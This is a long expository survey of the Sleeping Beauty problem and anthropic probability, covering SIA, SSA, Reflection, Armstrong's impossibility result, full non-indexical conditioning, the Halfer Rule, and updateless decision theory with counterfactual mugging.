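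This conflicts with Lewis's own Principal Principle, under which an agent should match her credence to the known chance of an event. The principle has an exception for someone with special information about the future, and Lewis held that Beauty gets such information when she learns that it is Monday. As Barlow notes, many people find this hard to accept. But Elga's answer has a similar problem, because he keeps the 1/2 for the coin about to be tossed and has to give up Sunday's 1/2 when Beauty wakes.

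Duplication removes the awkwardness about the future coin, because the researchers need the result on Sunday night to know whether to copy her, but the underlying disagreement remains. Barlow proves that, when the wakings happen one after another, the telephone principle he uses to derive SIA is equivalent to giving random events still in one's future their ordinary probabilities. A halfer who rejects Elga's third premise in the original problem must therefore refuse to agree with the caller in the duplication version.

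Halpern argues against premise 4 on the grounds that learning a fact can tell someone more than the fact itself. A man may give "I will find out" a low probability conditional on his wife being unfaithful, but if he learns that she is, that probability becomes 1. In the original problem nobody tells Beauty the day, so Halpern adds runs in which the researchers sometimes tell her on Monday what day it is. Under the dividing rule, her credence in Heads is 1/2 if she gets this news, as Elga wants, but if she doesn't, her credence in Heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3. Elga's third premise can therefore be true while his conclusion is false. The same gap appears if the researchers always tell her on Monday afternoon. Before the news, the dividing rule gives Heads 2/3 conditional on its being Monday. After the news it gives Heads 1/2, because the news is compatible with both outcomes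 of the toss.

### Reflection

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle rules out the change that Elga recommends. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) state it as the requirement that today's credence equal one's expectation of tomorrow's, also called the martingale condition, and note that it always holds under standard Bayesian updating. To see its appeal, suppose an agent will become certain of Heads if a fair coin lands Heads but will ignore the result and stay at 1/2 if it lands Tails. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 today, but she expects it to be 3/4 tomorrow, and a bookmaker who also knows this can make money from her.

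Elga considers a much weaker version, on which an agent who is certain that she will have credence x tomorrow, without receiving new information or suffering a mental mishap in between, should have credence x now. Beauty meets these conditions. Waking gives her no new information in Elga's sense, because it rules out no possible worlds, and the researchers do not give her the drug until after Monday's waking. Yet her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as she knew it would.

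He attributes the change to her location becoming relevant to the coin. On Sunday she might be unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02, but Heads has probability 1/2 given either time. On waking, Heads has probability 1/2 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday. Her credence in Heads is an average of these, so it must be below 1/2. A halfer can accept that the day has become relevant but disagree about the credence given Monday. Lewis's Beauty also averages, but her credence in Heads is 2/3 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday.

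Halpern tests the two rules against a still weaker requirement, that an agent's current credence lie between the lowest and highest credences it might later have. The dividing rule always meets this requirement if the agent never forgets. The other rule fails it in Beauty's case, because her credence in heads is 1/2 before she sleeps and can only be 1/3 when she wakes.

Reflection can also appear to fail without copies or memory loss. In a case that Halpern discusses, a prisoner has two clocks that run an hour apart. He knows that one is right and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The lights will go out at midnight if a fair coin has landed Heads and stay on if it has landed Tails. Suppose it is 11:30 and the slower clock is right. The prisoner sees that the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and that the lights are on. He has three equally likely possibilities to consider: 11:30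 with Heads, 11:30 with Tails, and 12:30 with Tails. He therefore gives Heads 1/3. If the faster clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, and he gives Heads 1/2. His expected credence in Heads at 11:30 is therefore 5/12, although he now gives Heads 1/2.

Halpern answers that the prisoner never knows when it is 11:30. Reflection applies to later moments that he can recognise, and it holds for those. To show this, Halpern changes the story so that the slower clock tells the true time and the prisoner is unsure which clock his jailer follows when switching off the light. At 11:30, there is a 3/4 chance that the light is on and he gives Heads probability 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that it is off and he is certain of Heads. His expected credence in Heads is therefore 1/2. A thirder cannot use this answer in Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, because Beauty always knows what day it is.

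### A dream before waking

In January 2026, Ackermans argued against halfers who, like Lewis, raise their credence in Heads when they learn that it is Monday. He supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. In each dream, she knows that she is dreaming and can reason as well as when she is awake. The researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, after erasing her memory of the day. While dreaming, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

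On Lewis's view, her waking evidence gives her no reason to move from 1/2. Her dreaming evidence is the same except that she has not yet learned that the researchers will wake her today, and Lewis holds that this extra item is irrelevant. So the dreaming Beauty also gives Heads 1/2. She must spread that 1/2 over "Heads and Monday" and "Heads and Tuesday", because both are possible while she is asleep. Let x be her credence in "Heads and Monday", which is then less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out "Heads and Tuesday" and conditions:

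P(Heads) = x / (x + 1/2).

This is below 1/2 for every x below 1/2. If we also assume that the dreams on the two days are equally likely and that the day is independent of the coin, then x is 1/4 and Heads gets 1/3, the thirder's answer.

A halfer may reply that Beauty's evidence has changed because she has lost track of the day since Sunday. Ackermans answers that the day is irrelevant to the coin during the dream, because she dreams on both days however the coin lands. A halfer may also reply that conditioning requires a set of possible observations of which exactly one will occur, and that Beauty has no such set because she can learn "the researchers woke me today" but never its opposite, since she would be asleep.

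Ackermans tests this second reply with another case. You do not know which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin without showing you the result, and if it lands Heads on any day but June 1, you die within five seconds. Five seconds pass and you are still alive. You could never have observed your own death, but it seems that you should now be nearly sure of Tails. Conditioning gives Heads a credence of 1/31. The rule that would save the halfer's position moves all your credence in "Heads, on a later day" to "Heads, on June 1", so your credence in Heads would still be 1/2.

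The halfer can also insist that the real Beauty does not dream, but must then explain why a dream that would occur either way, and that carries no information about the coin, should change Beauty's credence on waking. Schwarz's accuracy rule does not help, because it gives two answers to a Beauty who remembers both her Sunday credences and her dream. Averaging directly from Sunday to waking gives Heads 1/2. Averaging from Sunday to the dream gives each of the four combinations of coin and day 1/4, and averaging again from the dream to waking gives Heads 1/3.

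The argument is strong against anyone who accepts all of Lewis's premises, but it does not refute every halfer. Ackermans grants that it does not work against double halfers, who stay at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. A believer in SSA can also accept 1/3 by putting whole days into the reference class instead of wakings. Under Heads, one of the two days contains a waking, and under Tails both do, so Heads gets half the weight of Tails. Whether she is a halfer or a thirder would depend on the reference class she chose.

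### Armstrong's impossibility result

Elga and Lewis each hold on to one credence of 1/2 and let another go. In 2026 Armstrong proved that in Duplicate Sleeping Beauty one cannot keep everything that seems reasonable. His proof combines Simple Bayes, which applies whenever no world contains two agents in one's own state, with the martingale condition. It runs as follows:

- On Sunday there is one Beauty in each world and she has learned nothing, so Simple Bayes gives Tails 1/2.
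- On Monday she wakes, as she knew she would, so by the martingale condition Tails stays at 1/2.
- On Tuesday an agent who has read "room 1" exists under both Heads and Tails, so by Simple Bayes she gives Tails 1/2.
- An agent who has read "room 2" exists only under Tails, so she gives Tails 1.

Let q be Beauty's credence on Monday that she will read "room 2". The martingale condition from Monday to Tuesday requires

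1/2 = (1 − q) × 1/2 + q × 1 = 1/2 + q/2,

so q = 0. But if the coin landed Tails, one of the Beauties will read "room 2", and on Monday neither can rule out being the one. A credence of 0 is therefore unreasonable, and the assumptions contradict each other.

The proof does not assume that the two rooms are equally likely under Tails. For any q above 0, the last two lines of the list make Monday's credence in Tails (1 + q)/2, which is more than 1/2. If the rooms are equally likely, q is half the credence in Tails, so the credence in Tails is 2/3. This is the SIA answer, reached by working backwards from Simple Bayes on Tuesday.

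One reader objected that Armstrong had stated the martingale condition for observations, while Beauty never observes the coin. Armstrong first fixed this by giving her a tiny chance of seeing the result. He then wrote *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, which replaces the martingale condition with the law of total probability. Under this law, if exactly one of several cases must hold, the probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities given each case, weighted by the probability of each case.

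The cases here are Beauty's complete histories. Let h1 be "Sunday, awake on Monday, room 1" and h2 be "Sunday, awake on Monday, room 2". Every Beauty ends up with one of these histories and none ends up with both, so

P(Tails) = P(Tails | h1) × P(h1) + P(Tails | h2) × P(h2).

Simple Bayes sets the left side to 1/2 and the conditional probabilities on the right to 1/2 and 1. This gives the same equation as before, so P(h2) = 0. Monday's credences no longer appear in the equation, so one cannot avoid this result by saying that waking is an unusual kind of evidence or that Beauty has no definite credence when she wakes.

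The conflict comes from the claim that exactly one history will be hers. Simple Bayes makes Beauty use an outsider's probabilities on Sunday and Tuesday. For an outsider, the two histories are not alternatives, because both happen under Tails.

### What each theory gives up

The table shows the credence in Heads under three theories. Each gives Heads 0 after "room 2".

| Theory | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday, "room 1" | What it gives up |
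|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | The martingale condition from Sunday to Monday |
| SSA, among Beauties now in that world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Simple Bayes on Tuesday |
| SIA over whole histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Simple Bayes on Sunday |

SIA over whole histories counts complete lives instead of agents at a moment. There are three possible lives, one under Heads and two under Tails, and Beauty gives each a credence of 1/3 from the start. Her credences then satisfy the martingale condition throughout. But on Sunday she gives only 1/3 to Heads for a fair coin that nobody has tossed, which violates the Principal Principle even more plainly than Lewis's 2/3 does.

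SSA treats Sunday's credences as correct and carries them forward, while whole-history SIA treats Tuesday's as correct and carries them back. Ordinary SIA uses both, leaving a gap between them. Armstrong still prefers it because the gap falls on the night of the duplication, and SIA behaves like ordinary probability before and after.

He admits that, on this view, Beauty must change her mind after an observation that she fully predicted. If she could be duplicated while awake, she might know in advance that her credence about a past event would change halfway through an exercise routine. She could also bring about such a change herself. If the researchers let her choose how many copies of her there will be under Tails, and she chooses N in all, SIA gives Heads a credence of 1/(N + 1) afterwards.

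### Objections and replies

**Simple Bayes differs from Bayes' rule.** Several readers pointed out that "room 1" is evidence for Heads, since a Beauty is certain to be in room 1 under Heads but has only a 1/2 chance of being there under Tails. If her credence in Tails on Monday is t, Bayes' rule changes it to t/(2 − t) when she learns she is in room 1. With t = 1/2 that gives 1/3, but Armstrong uses 1/2. His number requires t = 2/3, which is the thirder's answer, so he seems to have assumed that answer.

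Armstrong agreed with the calculation but denied the assumption. Simple Bayes gives 1/2 on Tuesday separately, from the worlds in which an agent with this history exists, and t = 2/3 then follows. This contradicts Sunday's credence, which requires t = 1/2. One critic concluded that the condition needs another name, because it treats "I observed this" and "someone observed this" as the same evidence. The two differ in general, since a Beauty who has read "room 2" is certain that someone has read "room 1" and that she has not.

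This leaves the proof intact, but the proof now shows only that we must give up one of several further assumptions, not Bayes' rule. A halfer will readily give up Simple Bayes. Armstrong keeps it on the grounds that it should not matter when an agent starts to think about her copies. Under SSA, even after a woman has known for twenty years that she is the Beauty from room 1, her credence about the coin still depends on the fact that she could once have been someone else.

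Ignorance of one's place is not enough to explain why Beauty's credences violate the martingale condition. On Sunday she knows that she is the original, and on Monday she does not. Some readers took this loss of knowledge as a reason to exempt her from the condition. Armstrong replied with a case that has no copies, in which Beauty falls asleep in room 1 and the researchers move her at random to room 1 or room 2. She no longer knows which room she is in, but her credences satisfy the martingale condition throughout.

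Probabilities belong to centred worlds rather than to personal futures. In the exchange under *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, one commenter gave each of the eight centred worlds in the duplicate case a probability of 1/8. This is an ordinary probability distribution, so it satisfies the law of total probability. Conditioning on the day gives Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 on Monday, and conditioning on both Tuesday and "room 1" gives 1/2 again, as SIA does.

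Armstrong asked what the distribution implies about Monday if today is Sunday. It gives Monday probability zero, because no centred world is both Sunday and Monday. The commenter accepted this, arguing that for a physicalist the chance that Beauty will observe Monday is either 1, because some continuation of her will, or undefined, because once she knows her centred world she has nothing left to learn. Armstrong thought this conceded too much, since an outsider can already analyse these problems without difficulty, but an agent inside one needs probabilities for what she is about to see. The commenter agreed that the distribution does not supply consistent probabilities over whole personal histories. The theorem therefore applies only to people who want such probabilities, but that includes anyone who would ask on Sunday how likely she is to find herself in room 2.

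**Duplicates created and at once deleted restore consistency.** Suppose the researchers always duplicate Beauty, and if the coin lands Heads they destroy the copy in room 2 before it observes anything. On Sunday she now has three possible futures, namely h1, h2 and no further experience. She can give them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Tails then gets

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2,

with both of Tuesday's values still in place. Waking on Monday rules out the third future and raises Tails from 1/2 to 2/3, so waking is now real evidence. The dreamer in Ackermans's story who never wakes on Tuesday has the same function.

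One critic argued that a copy nobody ever hears from cannot matter. On this view, duplicating Beauty only on Tails is equivalent to always duplicating her and deleting the copy on Heads, and any theory that treats the two cases differently is flawed. Armstrong mostly agreed, and said that this favours SIA, which gives the same credences in both cases. But he did not think it solved the original problem, where Beauty wakes up in all of her possible futures, so no probability can go to a future in which she does not. With the deleted copy added, h1 and h2 are no longer exhaustive, which he considered a change to the problem.

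**False memories cause the same conflict without copies.** Another commenter describes a case in which researchers toss a coin. On Heads, they ask Beauty for her credence in Heads, and she answers. On Tails, they don't ask, but give her a false memory of having answered. In both cases they then ask whether she is sure. If she hears the original question and has no memory of having answered it, she knows the coin landed Heads. A moment later she remembers answering, as she would have on Tails. Each world contains only one agent, so Simple Bayes applies and gives Heads 1/2. She has gone from certainty to 1/2 without learning anything. If she instead carries her certainty forward, she gives Tails probability 0 even though she would have the same memory on Tails.

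Armstrong accepted the example and replied that he counts false memory as an anthropic problem too, since the agent does not know exactly who she is. This is a concession, because the case meets his own definition of a non-anthropic situation at every moment. He had argued that the trouble arises when one agent's history splits into two, and that births and deaths cause none. The example shows that it can also arise within a single history, if an agent who has passed through one information state later shares another with someone she could have been.

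## Rules that return to the original prior at every moment

One response to Armstrong's impossibility result is to extend Simple Bayes to every situation, including those with duplicates. An agent who does this never counts copies. At every moment she returns to the original prior, deletes the worlds that contain nobody in her information state, and rescales the rest. In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, she gives Heads 1/2 on Sunday, on Monday, and on Tuesday after reading "room 1", because someone in her state exists however the coin landed. After reading "room 2", she gives it 0. Her credences violate the martingale condition between Monday and Tuesday, since on Monday she knows that her credence in Heads may fall but cannot rise.

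### Two versions of the rule

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that an agent condition on everything she remembers and observes, but leave out the indexical information that these memories are hers. Her evidence is then only that someone with exactly these memories exists. For a hypothesis H about the world, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) gives

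P(H | h) = P(H) × P(someone is in state h | H) / Σ P(G) × P(someone is in state h | G),

where the sum runs over all the rival hypotheses G, including H. SIA would use the expected number of agents in state h instead of the chance that there is at least one.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, Meacham (2008) defends a rule called compartmentalised conditionalisation. The agent always starts from the credences she should have with no evidence. She deletes the worlds that her evidence excludes, rescales the others, and then divides each world's credence among the agents she might be in it. The part that deals with worlds is now called the Halfer Rule. It makes Beauty a double halfer, since neither waking nor learning that it is Monday excludes a world.

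SSA gives the same credences in worlds if its reference class contains only agents in exactly one's own state, a narrow class that Gunter rejects. Bostrom also keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. According to the summary of his argument in *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, the problem has five relevant positions instead of three, because the Beauties who know that it is Monday occupy two more. These are different observer-moments from the Beauties who don't know the day, so he sees no inconsistency between the two groups' credences.

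Neal, however, is a thirder. He points out that no two wakings are exactly alike, since a fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Let ε be the chance that a given waking has exactly the details Beauty now observes. The chance that some waking has them is ε under Heads and 1 − (1 − ε)² under Tails, so her credence in Heads is

ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε).

If all wakings are identical, ε is 1 and Heads gets 1/2. If ε is tiny, Heads gets almost exactly 1/3. Neal and Meacham therefore disagree about Beauty because they describe her evidence differently, and a halfer who uses this rule has to exclude the fly from that evidence.

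Meacham discusses a case in which such a detail matters. Under Tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on one day and a white room on the other. Under Heads, she wakes only once, and a second coin decides the colour of her room. When she sees black, she rules out half of the Heads worlds and none of the Tails worlds, so her credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing white would lower it by the same amount. On Elga's and Lewis's views, her credence in Heads stays at 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

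### A predictable drift

Armstrong objects to FNC in *Anthropics* with a case that involves private random bits. In a small version, there is either one copy of an agent or two, with equal prior probability. The copies start out identical and never communicate, and each sees its own series of random bits. A given copy has a chance of 2^−k of seeing any particular string of k bits. The chance that somebody sees that string is

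- one copy: 2^−k
- two copies: 1 − (1 − 2^−k)² = 2^−k × (2 − 2^−k).

The evidence is therefore 2 − 2^−k times as likely with two copies as with one. This factor is less than 2 because both copies may see the same string. The credence that there are two copies is (2 − 2^−k) / (3 − 2^−k), which gives the following values.

| Bits seen | Chance with one copy | Chance with two copies | Credence in two copies |
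|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 7/11 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 15/64 | 15/23 |

The credence tends to 2/3, the value that SIA gives from the start. All strings of the same length have the same effect, so the agent knows before she sees the first bit that her credence will move to 3/5 and then to 7/11.

Forgetting reverses the drift. Suppose there is either one copy or a hundred. After a long string, the odds in favour of a hundred copies are close to 100 to 1. If every copy then forgets all but the last bit, the odds drop to about 2 to 1, because at least one of a hundred copies would almost certainly have seen that bit.

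One reader replied that this was just the Sleeping Beauty problem again, but another commenter pointed out that the agent here neither loses her memory nor is copied before she receives the information.

The drift comes from how the agent chooses the proposition on which she conditions. Compare her with an outsider who decides in advance to ask whether anyone's first bit was 0. The outsider hears "yes" with probability 5/8, which raises her credence in two copies to 3/5. She hears "no" with probability 3/8, which lowers it to 1/3. Her expected credence is

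5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/2,

as the martingale condition requires. The agent never hears "no". If she sees 0 she conditions on "someone saw 0", and if she sees 1 she conditions on "someone saw 1", so her credence rises either way. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes much the same criticism. FNC's probabilities would suit an agent who had committed herself beforehand to guess only after one particular string, but FNC involves no such commitment.

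### Conitzer's two coins

The Halfer Rule can produce a predictable change even when everyone knows how many wakings there will be. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Whatever the results, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she cannot remember Monday's waking. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins or the days apart. How confident should she be that the two coins match?

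On Sunday, her credence that the coins match is 1/2. If she wakes and sees Heads, she can rule out only the world in which both coins landed Tails. The Halfer Rule gives each of the other three worlds 1/3, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. By symmetry, it also falls to 1/3 if she sees Tails. SIA weights each world by the number of wakings at which she would see Heads. There are two if both coins landed Heads and one in each of the mixed worlds, so the probability of a match stays at 1/2.

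The researchers may then tell her the day. If she has seen Heads and it is Monday, the second coin is equally likely to have landed either way, so the Halfer Rule returns her credence to 1/2. She could predict this change too. Conitzer considers it perhaps the most egregious violation of Reflection in this literature, because Beauty stays awake and forgets nothing while her credence changes.

A world in which the coins differ contains both observations, so neither can rule it out, but a world in which they match contains only one, so the other rules it out. The rule therefore favours worlds with more varied observations, as it did when a second copy could supply a second string of bits.

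Conditioning on the details of Beauty's experience, as Neal does, removes most of the effect. If each waking has its own random details, with chance ε of being the same as those Beauty observes, her credence in a match is (2 − ε)/(4 − ε). This is 1/3 when ε is 1 and approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks. But in the original problem, conditioning on the same details turns the halfer into a thirder.

Conitzer considers another way out for the halfer, which is to treat her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world. She then sees Heads with probability 1 if both coins landed Heads and 1/2 if they differ, which restores the answer of 1/2. Now suppose the researchers let her sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails. She sees Heads at every waking, so the three worlds with at least one Heads are equally likely and her credence that the coins match is 1/3. Her credence on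 seeing Heads would thus depend on whether the researchers would have woken her to see Tails. SIA gives 1/2 in both versions.

### Reasons for accepting such a rule

Neal's main reason is that an agent should use all her evidence. Conditioning on an irrelevant detail does no harm, and in puzzles about copies it is hard to know beforehand which details are irrelevant. He also wants to avoid reference classes. He thinks choosing one is closer to an ethical judgement than to a belief about the world, so it should not affect anyone's factual beliefs.

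The hypothesis that bacteria are intelligent illustrates the second reason. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so SIA with all intelligent observers as the reference class first multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by that factor. Conditioning on being human then cancels the increase, because very few intelligent observers would be human if the hypothesis were true. FNC leaves the odds unchanged throughout, because the intelligence of bacteria makes no difference to whether a human with one's memories exists.

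Neal tests his answer to Sleeping Beauty by giving Beauty a companion, the Prince, who wakes on both days however the coin lands and also forgets Monday. If he wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should give Heads a probability of 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake is 1/2 under Heads and 1 under Tails. Beauty has the same information and can talk to him, so Neal sees no reason for her to disagree. FNC guarantees agreement between companions who share all their non-indexical information. The example supports 1/3, but it does not favour FNC over SIA, which gives the same answer.

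Neal had also considered a calculation like Armstrong's. Between 1 and 20 people take part in an experiment, with each number equally likely, and each person tosses a coin three times. You take part and get Heads, Tails, Tails. If you condition only on the fact that some participant got this sequence, the probability rises from 0.0093 for one participant to 0.0690 for twenty. Neal calls this invalid because it leaves out your age, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. If you include those details, the chance that somebody matches you is almost exactly proportional to the number of participants, n. The probability of n participants is then n/210, which runs from 0.0048 to 0.0952, and the three tosses have no further effect.

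The drift, then, is already over for people with ordinary memories, and it would end for exact duplicates soon after their experiences diverged. This makes it hard to notice in practice, but an agent who knows she is about to diverge from her copies can still predict it.

Meacham's reason for favouring compartmentalised conditionalisation is that it keeps your credences stable. Suppose that if a fair coin lands Tails, scientists create n brains in vats every noon, all in your subjective state, and destroy half of them every midnight. If it lands Heads, they do nothing. According to Meacham, Elga's principles make you ever more certain of Tails and Lewis's make you ever more certain of Heads, while compartmentalised conditionalisation keeps your credence in each at 1/2.

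Meacham admits that his own rule has a counterpart to this problem. Suppose you will have one of n possible experiences in the next second. In the normal worlds you have one of them, while in the strange worlds scientists make n brains, one to have each experience. Whatever you experience rules out many normal worlds and no strange ones. He replies that this happens only because the strange worlds were chosen to match every outcome, and that it would not affect people with ordinary beliefs.

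### Worlds that contain every observation

That reply is less convincing if the universe may be large enough for chance to produce every possible set of memories. Gunter's objection to the narrowest reference class then applies to FNC too, because the existence of someone with your memories doesn't favor one theory over another.

Neal accepts the problem but thinks it is remote. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores one bit, there are about 10^(3 × 10^10) possible sets of memories. By his generous estimate, the observable universe has contained at most 10^42 observers. An exact duplicate is therefore unlikely unless the whole universe is larger than the observable part by a factor with about thirty billion digits. He recommends ignoring infinite universes for now, as everyone does in daily life, and doubts that inferences about our own region depend on whether the universe is vast or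 infinite.

These universes are hard to set aside because FNC itself favours them. Someone with exactly your memories has only a tiny probability of existing in a small universe, but is certain to exist in one that contains every observation. In the comments on Armstrong's *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, a critic concludes that under FNC we would almost at once become convinced that we live in an infinite soup of random noise. A small enough prior for such a universe would outweigh its advantage, but the prior would have to be extraordinarily small, and FNC provides no independent reason for making it so.

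### Is the drift a fault?

In the same post, Armstrong describes a version in which the drift starts late. A coin flip decides whether the number of copies is huge or far larger still, and the copies' experiences are random. For the first minute, both worlds contain every possible experience, so the odds stay even. The odds then shift towards the larger population, and settle once the possible histories greatly outnumber the copies in both worlds. The agent can foresee all of this during the first minute.

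One commenter, who favours SSA, sees nothing incoherent in a predictable change of credence, because the later agent has the same prior as the earlier one but different evidence. This is a fair description of FNC, since "someone has seen 0" is stronger evidence than "someone exists". Another commenter adds that FNC gives the right choices if the agent decides for all her identical copies, as she would under EDT.

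Armstrong objects that an agent who gives odds of 2 to 1 now, and knows she will give even odds in a minute, has no good account of why she should trust either. Appealing to different evidence justifies each credence separately, but it does not settle whether she should try to make her future self keep the present odds.

He makes the same objection to SIA with a different example. If a coin lands Tails, researchers duplicate the agent immediately, and if it lands Heads, they wait a minute before doing so. SIA gives odds of 2 to 1 for Tails during that minute and even odds afterwards. Here the odds change when the number of copies changes, whereas under FNC they can change while that number stays fixed.

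SSA with a wider reference class has a different fault, which is that your decision can change the odds it gives for a coin toss that is already over. Suppose a coin has produced one copy under Heads or ten under Tails, and you know that you are the last of them. If the class includes all copies, past and future, SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 for Heads, because the last copy is the whole class under Heads and a tenth of it under Tails. You also have a lever that will create 99 more copies, but only if the coin landed Heads. If you pull it, you become one of a hundred under Heads, and the odds become 10 to 1 for Tails.

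A defender replied that present choices are often evidence about past events, as stretching an arm is evidence about the brain states that led to it. But those brain states helped cause the movement, while nothing in the lever example connects the coin with the decision to pull the lever. Another commenter suggested leaving the later copies out of the reference class, which removes the effect. FNC, the Halfer Rule and SIA also avoid it, giving even odds whether or not you pull the lever, provided that the new copies never share your information state. Armstrong concludes from these cases that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept, and that problems about copies of an agent belong to decision theory.

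## Choosing a policy without updating

An agent who distrusts probabilities about copies can do without them by choosing updatelessly, which means following the policy with the highest ex ante value. For a world w and a policy π, let U(w, π) be the value of everything that happens in w if she and all her copies act as π directs. The ex ante value of π is then

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds. Her evidence still affects which act she performs, but it never changes P.

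Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed this approach, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), after puzzles about copies had led him to it. Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. A world is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine, perhaps many times. S returns the same Y every time it runs on X, so the choice of Y determines what happens in all those places together. It may also determine what happens where S never runs, for instance inside a predictor whose program always gives the same answer as S. Beauty therefore doesn't need to know which copy she is. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, until she learns the day she can act as though she were all her copies at once.

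In Dai's version, the agent has preferences over whole lists of histories, with one history for each program that might be the universe. The formula for V assumes that these preferences split into a probability for each program and a utility for how it runs, which is possible only if what she wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another.

Dai's original theory chooses an output for the one input received, and a later version chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both formally as UDT1 and UDT1.1. The difference matters when copies with different evidence have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees "1" and the other "2", each must answer A or B, and they win a prize only if their answers differ. A copy who considers only her own input has no reason to prefer either letter, so both may settle on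 A. If each compares the four possible mappings, she finds two that win, and any shared rule for breaking ties will make both copies follow the same one. The formula for V corresponds to UDT1.1.

### How the SIA weights arise

Suppose first that no world contains two agents in the same state and that the value of a policy is a sum of separate payoffs. Let u(w, a) be the payoff in w when an agent in state h does a. The act that the policy assigns to h then affects V only through

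Σ P(w) × u(w, a),

summed over the worlds that contain someone in h. Dividing by the total probability of those worlds does not change which act is best, and it turns the sum into the expected utility of a after conditioning on h. An agent who conditions and then chooses will therefore carry out the best plan without ever having computed it.

Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if her later preferences respect the choices she planned. Hanany and Klibanoff describe this consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating in ordinary expected utility theory, and Ghirardato derives expected utility and updating together from a set of axioms in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002). If consistency with a plan justifies updating, we should expect updating to hold only where it carries out the plan.

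Dai gives an example in which it does. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program must state the probability of red before each draw. It earns the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the colour drawn. There are 10! possible orders, and the best policy is the one with the highest average score over all of them. Among the orders that begin with a red ball, the second ball is red in 4/9, so the best reply p to "the first was red" maximises

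4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p),

which gives p = 4/9. After two reds the best reply is 3/8. These are the numbers that conditioning gives, although the program never sets the probability of any order to zero. It can leave the excluded orders out of the calculation because its reply makes no difference to them.

Now let a world contain n_h(w) agents in state h. They all do what the policy says, so if their payoffs add, the part of V that depends on the act a at h becomes

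Σ P(w) × n_h(w) × u(w, a).

Dividing this by Σ P(v) × n_h(v), the expected number of agents in h, gives the expected utility of a single act under the SIA posterior. In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, the weights in this posterior are the thirder's Monday weights.

Conditioning without counting the people in h would give the same factor to every world that contains someone in h, so it would sometimes lead to a different act. In his post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, Dai holds more generally that updating is appropriate only under certain conditions, and that uncertainty about who or when one is violates them.

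The derivation of the SIA weights has conditions of its own:

- Payoffs add across copies. They would not add for a Beauty who wants somebody to eat a cake and gains nothing if a second copy eats one too.
- The act at h does not change how many agents reach h. If it does, n_h(w) depends on a, and one cannot fix the weights before choosing.
- Payoffs at h do not depend on acts at other information states, and the act at h does not affect payoffs elsewhere.

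The expected number of agents in h must also be finite, as it must for SIA itself. Under these conditions, a causal reasoner who uses SIA makes the updateless choice at every information state. She acts as if Heads had probability 1/3, but the derivation does not show that she believes it. An agent who updates and then counts her copies' acts would need different weights.

### Counterfactual mugging

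An agent's payoff can depend on how she would act in other information states even when there are no copies of her. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, Omega tells the agent so and asks her for $100. If it lands Tails, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts she would have paid the $100 on Heads.

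In Dai's version she starts with $100. Suppose that Omega never errs. The two policies then have these values:

- Pay when asked: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10,100 = 5,050.
- Refuse: 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 100 = 100.

The updateless agent pays, and paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p whether or not she would pay, paying is better on average by 5,000 × (2p − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive for any p above 0.505.

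Once Omega has asked for the $100, an agent who updates gives Heads a credence of 1 under SIA, SSA or Simple Bayes, because only the Heads world contains someone in her information state. She therefore expects paying to lose her $100. No reweighting by the number of agents in that state can change this, because the number is 0 in the world where the $10,000 arrives. The reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse at this stage, though they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

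The updateless calculation is the same whether Omega predicts the agent's choice by running an exact simulation of her, from a proof about how she decides, or from long acquaintance with her. With a simulation, the formula might apply, because someone in the agent's state then exists under Tails. If the simulated agent cares about the real one's money, she should pay under SIA. With the other two methods, there is no second agent to count, so the formula can't be applied this way.

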